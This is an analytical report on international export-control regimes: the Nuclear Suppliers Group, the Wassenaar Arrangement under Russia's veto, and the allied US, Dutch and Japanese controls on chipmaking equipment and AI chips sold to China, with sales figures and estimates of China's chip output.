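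At first, the group required safeguards only on what a country imported, so a state could buy an inspected reactor and run an uninspected one beside it. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq uncovered a secret weapons programme that had used dual-use equipment from Western firms. In 1992 the NSG responded by adding a second list, for dual-use goods, and a stricter condition called full-scope safeguards. Every state except the five recognised nuclear powers now had to put all its nuclear material under inspection before it could buy anything on the trigger list.

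Each member still licenses its own exports. If one refuses a dual-use sale, it tells the others, who are supposed to consult it before approving the same sale. None of this binds suppliers outside the group. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Libya, and his network ordered parts from a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member. Western authorities intercepted a shipment of those parts in October 2003 because intelligence services had been watching the network.

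### The promise to importing states

Suppliers could attach such conditions because most of their customers had already accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards. In exchange, Article IV confirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The treaty also commits all members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

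Importing states have complained since the 1970s that suppliers narrowed this promise after the importers signed the treaty. The suppliers wrote their guidelines in private, without their customers, and withheld plants that the treaty allows. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and had arranged to buy a plutonium-separation plant from France, but it dropped the purchase in early 1976 under American pressure.

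In 2011, the NSG added criteria for selling enrichment and plutonium-separation technology. One was that the buyer should have signed an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access and that the NPT does not require. Brazil and Argentina had not signed one, but as members of the group they obtained wording that lets their regional inspection system count instead. Importers outside the group did not have the same chance to negotiate an exception.

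Suppliers answer that the right in Article IV is conditional on not seeking weapons, and that a right to enrich uranium does not oblige anyone to sell an enrichment plant. The treaty's wording supports this. The importers have a better case on procedure, because the suppliers set the new terms themselves. Even so, the promise of civilian nuclear technology was real. About thirty countries run nuclear power reactors, many of them bought abroad, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the treaty.

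### India, Pakistan and the use of the veto

India never joined the NPT, so the full-scope condition of 1992 shut it out of the nuclear market. In 2005, President George W. Bush agreed to reopen civil nuclear trade with India as part of a closer strategic partnership. This required an exception from the NSG, which then had 45 members. India offered to place 14 of the 22 power reactors it had built or was building under IAEA safeguards. The other eight stayed outside inspection. India also repeated a voluntary promise not to test nuclear weapons again.

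Critics argued that the deal would reward a state for staying out of the treaty. They added that India was short of uranium, so importing fuel for civilian reactors would free its own uranium for weapons. Supporters replied that three decades of denial had not stopped India from building an arsenal, and that inspectors would now see more of its reactors. Both arguments have force, but the critics' first objection mattered more for the NSG, because the deal showed that the group would make an exception to its strictest rule for a sufficiently important customer.

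Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to object, but they gave way after heavy American lobbying, and the group approved the waiver on 6 September 2008. Any one of them could legally have blocked it. But a veto is effective only if a government is willing to withstand the pressure to drop it, and these small states had far more at stake in their relations with Washington than in the Indian market. The waiver's commercial benefits went largely to countries other than the United States. Russia and Kazakhstan sold India uranium, while American firms, wary of India's liability law, built no reactors there in the following decade.

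When China joined the NSG in 2004, it had already committed to build reactors at Chashma in Pakistan, which is also outside the NPT. It later agreed to supply two more there and two larger ones near Karachi, and claimed that an agreement made before it joined covered them. The United States and others rejected this claim, but the NSG has no penalty for a member that ignores its guidelines, and China built the reactors. They are under IAEA safeguards, but supplying them breached the guidelines because Pakistan has other nuclear facilities that are not.

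In May 2016, India applied to join the NSG, and Pakistan applied within days. China insisted that the group first settle how to treat any applicant outside the NPT, and several other members also had doubts. The NSG has discussed the question repeatedly without agreeing. India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, Wassenaar in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018. China belongs to none of those three. It applied to all of them in the 2000s, according to SIPRI, but members worried about its exports of sensitive goods, and China lost interest.

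### One list and 42 licensing systems

Wassenaar replaced CoCom after the Cold War, when Western governments wanted Russia as a partner. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, records a decision to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world high-technology market. CoCom's members began negotiating a successor in November 1993. The NSG took over CoCom's list of atomic goods. Wassenaar's founding document states that the arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states.

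The Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 members include the United States, nearly all of the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Turkey, South Africa and Russia. Taiwan, Israel and Singapore are not members, but CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* points out that all three voluntarily adopt similar controls. The control list therefore has influence well beyond the membership.

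Wassenaar members keep one list for munitions and one for dual-use goods, which has separate categories for electronics and computers. Each state writes the lists into its own law and may go further. Just Security describes Wassenaar as a minimum standard for national controls. A listed item needs an export licence, but the member state alone decides whether to grant it.

Suppose two members make the same chipmaking machine and a Chinese firm asks both for one. The first refuses. The second may approve the sale, but must tell the others within about two months if the machine is on the list of sensitive goods. The first member learns that it has lost the business and can do nothing about it through Wassenaar. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, members cannot veto each other's proposed exports and do not review them case by case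 beforehand. In the two-supplier example with A and B, notification would improve A's chance of detecting B's sales, but the rules attach no payment or penalty to what A finds.

Information exchange works less well when a rival belongs to the group. The Center writes that Russia has tended to treat it as a chance to gather intelligence. Other members therefore have reason to withhold the most useful details.

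### Russia's veto after 2022

Wassenaar was slow even before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Its members hold one plenary meeting a year, and CSIS estimates that adding a technology to the list can take up to three years. Since the invasion, Russia has vetoed additions, including proposals on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and industrial 3D printing. SIPRI reports that Russia has done the same in the NSG and the missile regime. Western states were imposing sanctions on Russia, and it had little reason to approve new restrictions on goods it wanted to buy.

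The other members couldn't expel Russia, because Wassenaar has no expulsion procedure, and creating one or removing Russia would need Russia's consent. They also didn't want to dissolve the arrangement, because many countries have built their export laws on its lists. Some European governments feared that a new group would look like a coalition against China and endanger their trade with it. CSIS warns that an attempt to exclude Russia could drive out other members too.

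Governments instead put the blocked items on their national lists. CSIS compiled the main steps of 2024:

| Date in 2024 | State | Goods under new or wider controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | France | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 11 March | United Kingdom | Quantum computing, semiconductors, additive manufacturing |
| 19 June | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
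| 1 July | Italy | Semiconductors, quantum technologies |
| 1 August | Spain | Dual-use technologies |
| 14 August | Australia | Its general list of defence and strategic goods |
| 6 September | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, advanced transistor technology, additive manufacturing |
| 7 September | Netherlands | Advanced chipmaking equipment |
| 8 September | Japan | Semiconductors, quantum computing, scanning electron microscopes |
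| 15 September | Finland | Dual-use goods, under a new export control act |
| 3 October | Norway | "Critical goods and technologies" |

The measures were formally separate, but several states used the same threshold for quantum computers, 34 qubits (the basic units of such a machine) combined with a low error rate. They had prepared it together in Wassenaar's technical discussions, and they could still use that work after Russia's veto stopped the formal decision. SIPRI regards this preparatory role as one reason that the regimes have survived.

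### The American licence exception

On 6 September 2024, BIS issued a rule intended to turn these parallel measures into a system. Covington's *US Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains that the rule created worldwide licence requirements, even for exports to allies, for goods that the United States and its partners had agreed to control outside a multilateral regime. The rule also created an exception, called Implemented Export Controls (IEC), for states with equivalent controls.

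The exception covers exports to and among those states, and transfers within them, according to JD Supra's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing, Quantum Computing, and Advanced Semiconductor*. If a partner has matched the American control on one type of quantum component but not another, American firms can export the first to it without a licence but must apply for one to export the second. By late 2024, CSIS counted eleven eligible countries (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia) and 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for each technology. BIS lists the eligible countries and items in a table on its website and can add a country without renegotiating with the rest. It added Denmark, Finland and Japan on 17 September 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and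 Destinations* (2024).

The arrangement gives B an incentive to join, and A gives up almost nothing by offering it, since A mostly removes a burden it has just imposed. It also takes away the veto, because no partner can stop the others from trading freely with one another. But the incentive is small, because easier trade in quantum parts with the United States will not make up for losing a large Chinese customer. The exception also depends on which controls a state has adopted, not on how it handles applications from China, so a partner could match every entry and still be more generous in licensing the sales that worry Washington.

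This framework did not cover AI chips. To control them, the United States relied on its own rules and on separate talks, including talks with the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking machines.

### How the EU got round the veto

Russia's veto caused a particular problem for the European Union. EU members share a list of dual-use goods, but national authorities issue the licences, and the European Commission could update the list only to reflect commitments under the international regimes. The Commission still updated the list every year, but it could not add the items that Russia had blocked, and members' national controls on those items diverged. In 2024, Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, described the resulting loophole, in which a company could move goods freely from a member state that controlled them to one that did not, and export them from there.

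EU law already offered a partial remedy. A member can notify the Commission of its national control list, and other members may then require licences for the same goods. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the July 2026 compilation of these lists contains entries from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. Other members don't have to apply these entries, so the loophole closes only where they do.

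The more thorough solution depended on how the law was interpreted. Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual Use Export Control List* reports that the Commission may amend the list in line with "obligations and commitments" that member states have accepted as members of the regimes. A January 2024 white paper proposed that states could accept such commitments without a formal decision by the regime. Ministers backed further work on this in May 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) records that on 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission they had all accepted additional commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement".

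That regulation took effect in November 2025 and added quantum computers and very powerful chips to the common list. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) cites a European Parliament research briefing that presents the regulation as a way around Russia's veto. All 27 EU members still had to accept the commitments, but Russia's agreement was no longer needed.

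A second round followed in 2026. The member states confirmed more commitments on 15 April, and a new list took effect on 20 November. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) sets out the chip thresholds. The 2025 list covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 6,000. The 2026 list adds chips for data centres with a TPP from 1,600 up to 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92:

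performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's advanced logic dies, in square millimetres

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 3,200 on a 500-square-millimetre die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) has a performance density of 6.4 and needs a licence. A chip with the same TPP on a 600-square-millimetre die has a density of 5.3 and does not need one. The economist Robert Rogowsky notes that the United States introduced performance density when it widened its chip controls in October 2023. The EU's minimum TPP and density for this band are the same as those in the American rule.

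The 2026 list also adds equipment for coating wafers with the light-sensitive materials that EUV lithography needs, for inspecting EUV masks and for cleaning single wafers. These entries probably matter more than the ones for chips, because European firms make important chipmaking tools. The AI chips in Europe mostly come from American designers and Taiwanese factories, so controls on the chips mainly stop Europe from becoming a transit route.

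EU sanctions ban selling Russia anything on the common list, so the new entries also bar Russia from buying the goods whose control it had blocked. Norway, which is outside the EU, normally copies such updates into its own list and is expected to do so again, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026).

### Wassenaar in 2026

Wassenaar members can still agree on changes to controls on uncontroversial goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updated entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater lights. Many of the changes that the EU adopted from the regimes in 2026 relaxed controls, for example by raising the power limits for industrial lasers and the energy limit for battery cells. National Law Review's two examples of stricter controls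 both come from the Australia Group, to which Russia does not belong. That group lowered the threshold for DNA synthesis machines from 1,500-base chains to 500-base chains. The groups deal with different goods, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the view that Russia is more of an obstacle in Wassenaar than the consensus rule itself.

SIPRI's review of 2025, *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, found that a growing number of states had adopted controls on items that Russia had vetoed in Wassenaar. It also found no serious effort to dismantle the existing regimes. But in March 2025, the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back contact with foreign governments. The 2024 licence exception needs officials to compare other states' rules with American ones, so less contact makes it harder to extend.

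SIPRI suggests that members might review China's old applications to join, in the hope that China would bring its export controls closer to the common lists. This could help keep missile parts and weapons materials out of dangerous hands, an aim China shares at least in part. For chips, admitting China would be self-defeating because it would gain a veto over controls meant to restrain it.

### Comparing chips with nuclear material

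In the nuclear system, states without nuclear weapons promise by treaty not to acquire them, suppliers attach conditions to their goods, and IAEA inspectors visit the buyers. Wassenaar members share a control list and exchange information, but the arrangement requires no promise from buyers and has no inspectors. Current chip controls are closer to Wassenaar, although several proposals for AI institutions borrow from the nuclear model.

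Chips resemble nuclear material in some useful ways. Both are physical dual-use goods, and large-scale use of either needs a building that is hard to hide. In both industries, the equipment for making the product is more sensitive than the product itself. Suppliers sell reactor fuel fairly freely but restrict enrichment technology, much as a state might sell some chips but withhold the lithography machines that print them.

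Chips are also easier to count. Nuclear inspectors work from a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Measurements of nuclear material are never exact. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its instruments are off by 1%, an apparent shortfall of 80 kg could be a real loss or a measurement error, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. Chips can be counted individually and can carry serial numbers, so an inspector with access could in principle account for every one.

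An accurate inventory is better evidence of peaceful use for plutonium than for chips. Plutonium in a civilian store cannot become a weapon unless someone moves or processes it, so a complete count is strong evidence that it is being used peacefully. But the same chip can run hospital software and then a military programme without leaving its rack, and a customer abroad can use it over a network, so an inspector who finds every chip in place still knows little about what the chips have been computing.

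Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while newer processors overtake a leading AI chip within a few years. A single illegal shipment of chips therefore does less lasting harm than a similar loss of plutonium, but regulators have to keep revising their thresholds. A group that needs three years to add an item will often be regulating the previous generation of chips.

The biggest difference between nuclear and chip controls is what buyers receive. Under the NPT, most states agreed to inspection in exchange for Article IV's promise of access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs. Chip importers get no such promise. They receive a licence that the supplier can change or withdraw, and no assurance about what their rivals will do with their own compute. There is also no general rule against owning powerful chips, so states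 do not need an exemption from one. Suppliers can make inspection a condition of sale, as the NSG did, but chip buyers have less reason to accept it, and a state targeted by the controls has no reason to accept it if it expects to be refused anyway.

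## The 2023 agreement between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking machines

In January 2023, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict China's access to the machines that make advanced chips. Five firms in these countries dominate the business: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Russia's veto ruled out new controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, so the three governments negotiated directly and wrote the results into their national rules.

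The Netherlands had already stopped licensing exports to China of its most advanced chipmaking machines, which use EUV lithography. According to CSIS, it did so in 2019, after the first Trump administration reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence about the dangers. In an October 2020 memo, the Dutch defence ministry concluded that further exports of advanced chip technology would make a NATO country more likely to face advanced weapons one day. It also noted that the United States had made "an emphatic appeal" against selling EUV technology to China. ASML could still sell immersion DUV machines to China.

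### The American controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, BIS issued rules on China covering AI chips and the means of making them. For years, the United States had blocked chip sales only to customers with open ties to the Chinese military, so shell companies could buy the same chips and pass them on. The new rules required exporters to get a licence to send high-end AI chips to anyone in China.

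The manufacturing rules aimed to stop Chinese-owned factories from making chips beyond a certain generation, which the industry labels in nanometres (smaller is newer). BIS set the limit at 16 nanometres for processors, 18 nanometres for DRAM and 128 layers for NAND, the memory that keeps data when the power is off.

BIS listed 11 types of machine that only advanced production needs, and applied a presumption of denial to sales of them to Chinese-owned companies. Many other machines can make both old and new chips, and exporters needed a licence for these only if the receiving factory made chips more advanced than the rule's threshold. SMIC could therefore expect a refusal for either kind of machine at its 14-nanometre plants, but could keep buying general-purpose machines for its 28-nanometre plants. BIS was more lenient with foreign-owned factories in China, and gave South Korean and Taiwanese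 companies one-year authorisations to keep equipping theirs.

CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* gives two reasons why Washington acted before its allies had agreed. Chinese firms were buying equipment as fast as they could because they expected controls, so a long negotiation would have done more harm than good. American officials also wanted to show that the United States would itself bear the costs it was asking its allies to bear.

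The American ban was a gamble because its effect depended on what Dutch and Japanese firms did. CSIS judged that China alone would probably need decades to replace the American machines, but only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Firms in those countries had mostly stayed out of the product lines that American companies dominated, because developing a rival machine could cost billions of dollars and win only a small share of the market. The ban gave them a stronger reason to develop one, because they could sell it in China without American competition.

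Acting first should have weakened the American bargaining position, as in the two-supplier example. The Netherlands and Japan still joined within four months, partly because both rely on the United States for their security, which the example leaves out. They also agreed to much less than a complete cutoff.

### An understanding without a published text

The three governments reached an agreement in late January 2023 but did not announce it, probably to give China less reason to retaliate. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because the governments had yet to work out some details.

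CSIS reconstructed the main terms from sources with knowledge of the talks. The Netherlands and Japan would not let their firms replace the American equipment withheld under US export controls, and they would stop sales of advanced lithography machines. The United States could not have stopped those sales by itself, because Dutch and Japanese firms made more than 99% of the main lithography machines in 2019.

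The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced new controls in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023, and they took effect that September. They added a licence requirement for ASML's best immersion DUV machines, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a congressional investigation of the five toolmakers, these machines can work on chips as advanced as 5 nanometres, though probably with many defects. (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party.)

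Japan announced its controls later in March and applied them from July. They covered 23 types of equipment, a wider range than the Dutch controls, because Japanese firms make more kinds of machines. The list included tools for depositing, etching, heating and cleaning the layers of a chip, and for coating and inspecting masks, the plates that carry the chip's pattern. It also included immersion lithography machines, which Nikon makes.

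The Netherlands and Japan later added to their control lists. In September 2024, the Netherlands extended its licence requirement to two older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and 1980i. The United States had until then controlled their sale to advanced Chinese factories under its own law, so the extension also moved the licensing decision to the Dutch government. In January 2025, the Netherlands announced controls on certain measuring and testing equipment from April, and Japan proposed adding 21 items to its list.

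### Why neither ally named China

The Wassenaar list gave the Netherlands authority over EUV machines but not over immersion DUV. It covers a lithography machine if its light has a wavelength below 193 nanometres, or if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less by this formula:

minimum resolvable feature = wavelength × 0.35 ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. An immersion machine uses light of exactly 193 nanometres and has an aperture of about 1.35, so its calculated minimum feature size is 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres. It therefore needs no licence under either test. The formula does not account for the repeated exposures that let Chinese firms print finer features.

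EU law gave the Dutch government two ways around this. Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state require a licence for an unlisted item that may help someone build weapons of mass destruction. BIS had written at length about Chinese supercomputers that simulate nuclear explosions and missile flight, and CSIS thinks BIS did so partly to remind the Dutch of this power. Article 9 allows national controls for reasons of public security or human rights, but the member state must notify the European Commission. The Dutch regulation relied on Article 9, which suited Schreinemacher's broader aims. Besides preventing military use, she wanted to avoid strategic dependence on others and keep the Dutch lead in technology.

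Either article allowed the cabinet to act without a new law, which was an advantage for a coalition with a thin majority. Japan's government likewise used an existing law, a 1949 foreign trade act that lets it require licences for the sake of international peace and security.

Neither the Netherlands nor Japan mentioned China when it announced its controls. One reason was fear of retaliation, according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*, and China's foreign ministry did threaten both countries. The other was legal habit, since Dutch policy is formally neutral between countries, as is the Wassenaar Arrangement. German officials told CSIS that they could single out a country only through sanctions, which need the agreement of every EU member. Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said his government did "not have one particular country in mind".

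On paper, the allied rules are broader than the American ones, since a Japanese firm needs a licence to ship a listed machine anywhere. Their effect in practice depends on how officials treat applications to ship to China. Officials need not publish this, so outsiders can compare the three countries' lists but have little chance of comparing their decisions. The American rules set a presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned advanced factories. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan's rules would not, and Schreinemacher described Dutch licensing as case by case.

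The Netherlands and Japan did not copy the American Entity List or the American controls on services. Kevin Wolf, a former head of US export administration, told the Senate in February 2023 that the deal also lacked a specific control on goods for Chinese firms that make chipmaking equipment.

Japan had already seen firms avoid an export control that applied only to goods leaving the country. In 2019, it began to require individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea, and Japanese producers moved production to subsidiaries there. This was legal because Japan has no equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule.

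### The American rule of December 2024

On 2 December 2024, BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List and extended the foreign direct product rule to many kinds of chipmaking equipment. The rule covered machines made in countries such as Malaysia, Israel and South Korea, including those made in factories that Dutch and Japanese companies ran there.

BIS exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. Both had issued their own country-wide controls on advanced equipment, and the exemption left decisions about exports from their territory mostly to them. The United States had offered European governments no such exemption in the 1982 pipeline dispute.

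The exemption put American toolmakers at a disadvantage. They needed licences to sell to nearly every Chinese chipmaker of concern, while ASML and Tokyo Electron could supply many of the same customers from the Netherlands and Japan. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants BIS to apply the foreign direct product rule to the allies if diplomacy fails, and a bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would also press them to tighten their controls.

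### South Korea, Taiwan and Germany

South Korea got no exemption because American officials decided that it had no equivalent controls. The rule covered its chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), although BIS could exempt it later if it adopted matching rules. South Korea had more to lose than most countries. About 60% of its chip exports, worth $66 billion, went to customers in China in 2022 (some of them, such as Apple, only assemble products there). Samsung and SK hynix have invested more than $20 billion in factories in the Chinese cities of Xi'an and Dalian.

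Taiwan publicly promised to help enforce the American chip rules soon after October 2022. It also limits what its citizens and firms may do for the Chinese chip industry, through laws separate from its export controls.

Germany's main asset is Carl Zeiss SMT, the only supplier of the lenses and mirrors in ASML's machines. ASML warned investors in its 2024 annual report that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss could not deliver for a long period. American officials asked Germany in March 2024 to block shipments of Zeiss optical components to China, and Bloomberg reported that the German government was reluctant. That July, however, Germany added some etching and inspection equipment to its national export control list. German officials told CSIS that the aim was to align with the American controls.

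### Who gained and who lost sales

Sales to China grew quickly after the controls began. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025) puts the five toolmakers' combined sales to Chinese state-owned firms at $9.5 billion in 2022 and $26.2 billion in 2024. It also gives the share of their Chinese revenue that came from these firms, which is enough to calculate their sales to other Chinese customers.

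| Five toolmakers combined | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to China | about $23 billion | $38 billion |
| of which to state-owned firms | $9.5 billion | $26.2 billion |
| of which to other customers | about $13 billion | about $12 billion |
| China's share of total revenue | about 25% | 39% |

State-owned firms thus account for all of the growth. The committee counts a company as state-owned if the Chinese government ultimately holds at least 50.1% of it, so the figures include ordinary commercial chipmakers that are majority-owned by provincial or city governments. The figures follow each company's own financial year, and these don't quite match, but that cannot explain a near-tripling.

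Much of the equipment in the $26.2 billion total was for older kinds of chip, which the three governments had chosen not to restrict, so the total does not measure breaches of the agreement. The committee did not claim that any toolmaker had broken the law. Some toolmakers told the committee that customers elsewhere had cut their spending in 2023, which freed them to ship backlogged Chinese orders.

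By 2024, all five companies depended heavily on China, which provided 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue, 42% of Lam's, 41% of KLA's, and 36% of ASML's and of Applied Materials'. At ASML, the change is clearest in the number of lithography machines sold. The table shows China's share of those machines, based on data ASML gave the House Select Committee on the CCP.

| China's share of ASML machines sold | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
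|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography (older types) | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

American firms did worse than their allied competitors with the Chinese customers that worried Washington most. The committee added up sales to Chinese companies that were already on a US restricted list at the time. The three American toolmakers' sales to these companies fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's more than tripled, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion respectively.

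Only some of these extra sales are backfilling. ASML has no American rival in lithography, so most of its extra sales took nothing from an American firm. Tokyo Electron competes with Applied Materials and Lam in etching and deposition, so its gains are better evidence that American firms lost orders to an ally. The American government was also less strict than its complaints suggest. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates between 2021 and 2024, and BIS approved 110 and refused 22. Most of these were probably for older-generation equipment.

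The figures help explain why the allies could afford to join. They gave up sales of a narrow range of advanced machines, and Chinese customers bought more of the less advanced ones. Nishimura expected little effect on Japanese companies' earnings, and Japan paired its controls with more public money for Rapidus, a new maker of advanced chips. ASML's chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, said in November 2022 that even shutting China out of all growth would not much change the company's outlook for 2030, because customers would build the factories elsewhere.

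Some toolmakers nevertheless think unilateral American controls harm their competitiveness and want to limit or weaken those controls, as the House Select Committee on the CCP acknowledged in its letters to the companies. Their complaint is reasonable when the controls don't apply to their rivals. ASML and Tokyo Electron may lose more later, when Chinese buyers have equipped their factories or found domestic suppliers. ASML expected China to account for a little over 25% of its machine sales in 2025.

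### Stockpiles, servicing and components

Japan's controls came into force nine months after the American ones, and the Netherlands' came into force after eleven. Chinese firms used the time to buy equipment. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis of customs data that CSIS cites. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan.

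The same thing happened again with a less advanced machine. After the Dutch controls took effect, Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and 2100i fell to zero, but orders for the less advanced NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Buyers said they wanted it for older chips. It is useful for making 28-nanometre chips but can also make 7-nanometre ones, and the House Select Committee on the CCP suspects that some of the machines went to advanced factories. In late 2025, the committee still regarded the NXT:1980i as restricted only for certain Chinese companies.

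Lists of forbidden customers have a similar weakness, even for American firms. Lam's sales to companies already on a restricted list fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. But its sales to all companies listed by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion over the same period. Many of these companies were not listed until December 2024. The committee thinks new companies were buying in place of those that no longer could.

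A stockpile of chipmaking machines is less secure than a stockpile of chips because the machines need constant maintenance. ASML's machines depend on spare parts and trained engineers, so ending that support would gradually reduce what Chinese factories could do with equipment they already own. American citizens and firms need a licence to service advanced Chinese factories, but Dutch and Japanese citizens and firms mostly do not.

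The Dutch government allegedly declined to renew ASML's licence to service and supply parts for some machines already in China, but in 2025 the company still had a repair centre in Beijing, which it was reportedly upgrading. ASML had applied for American licences to send parts to two companies that make chips for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, and BIS had approved none of the applications the committee saw. However, ASML could serve the same customers from the Netherlands in most cases.

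The committee treats servicing as a loophole to close, but suggests that BIS could license some visits that help protect the machine itself, as with certain lithography equipment. An engineer who maintains a machine can also see what the factory is doing with it, so withdrawing all engineers would deprive the coalition of one of its few sources of information about breaches.

The other large gap in the controls is components. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their parts from outside suppliers, and a Chinese firm trying to replace ASML needs the same lenses, lasers and valves. BIS put SMEE, the leading Chinese lithography company, on the Entity List in December 2022 and restricted some components, but the allies adopted no controls as broad.

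### How many AI chips China makes

Chinese firms can make AI chips without EUV, but not in large numbers. SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for Huawei by 2023. Most estimates of output concern Huawei's Ascend range, in which the 910C was the most powerful model in 2025. The House Select Committee on the CCP collected three for that year:

- The US government expected no more than 200,000 Ascend chips.
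- Figures in the Financial Times implied the equivalent of 250,000 910Cs.
- SemiAnalysis, a research firm, expected about 800,000. It counted on a stockpile of parts that a foundry may have supplied in breach of export controls.

The highest estimate therefore partly reflects a failure of enforcement, not what Chinese factories can do by themselves. SemiAnalysis expected output to drop to about 300,000 in 2026 if China still lacked enough HBM. CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, plans to produce more HBM. In late 2025 CXMT was still not on the Entity List, although it was a customer of four of the five toolmakers.

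Huawei's 910C does up to 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,800. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of 36,000 to 40,000, so 300,000 910Cs equal roughly 100,000 B200s. The committee cites a forecast that American companies would deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025. Not all of those chips were as powerful as a B200, but their combined performance would still far exceed that of 300,000 910Cs.

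At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei claimed to have deployed more than 1,000 super-nodes, groups of tightly linked 910C chips, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). A full-size super-node holds 384 chips, so 1,000 would contain about 384,000. This is the company's own running total, and some super-nodes may be smaller, but it fits an output of a few hundred thousand chips a year better than one of millions.

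Huawei also brought the launch of its Ascend 960DT forward from late 2027 to the first quarter. It hopes to make up for weaker chips by linking up to 100,000 of them, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. DeepSeek, a customer, plans to install at least 160,000 of the current 950DT model at a single data centre in Inner Mongolia. That would be more than half of the 300,000 chips SemiAnalysis forecast for a whole year, though the chip models differ. Huawei admitted at the conference that supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

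### Did the controls slow China down or speed it up?

One sign that the controls worked is that China's capacity for advanced processors has grown little since the United States put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020 and added country-wide equipment controls in 2022, while its share of older chips has risen. An official Chinese plan of 2015 aimed for domestic immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. By late 2025, SMIC was testing a Chinese DUV prototype, but no Chinese firm had a commercially viable one. China subsidized both advanced and older chips but could freely buy machines only for the older ones. The controls may therefore explain the difference in growth, although advanced chips are also harder to make.

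The opposing argument is that the controls gave Chinese suppliers customers they would not otherwise have had. A chipmaker that can buy from Applied Materials has little reason to risk its production on an untested Chinese tool, but one that fears losing access has more reason to try it. China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, told his Japanese counterpart in 2023 that the "blockade will only further stimulate China's determination for independence". He had an interest in saying so, but some evidence supports him. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023. SiCarrier, a state-owned toolmaker with close links to Huawei, sought $2.8 billion from investors in 2025. Analysts now expect Chinese products to supply 90% of the domestic market for AI chips, according to *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* in Tom's Hardware.

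China began much of this effort before the controls. Its main state chip fund raised about $52 billion in two rounds, in 2014 and 2019, and $48 billion in a third in 2024. China would probably have spent this money without the controls. The controls more likely affected demand for domestic equipment, by making Chinese chipmakers willing to try it. A 90% share of the home market is also weak evidence of progress if buyers cannot get enough chips, and Chinese AI developers still rely largely on Nvidia chips for training.

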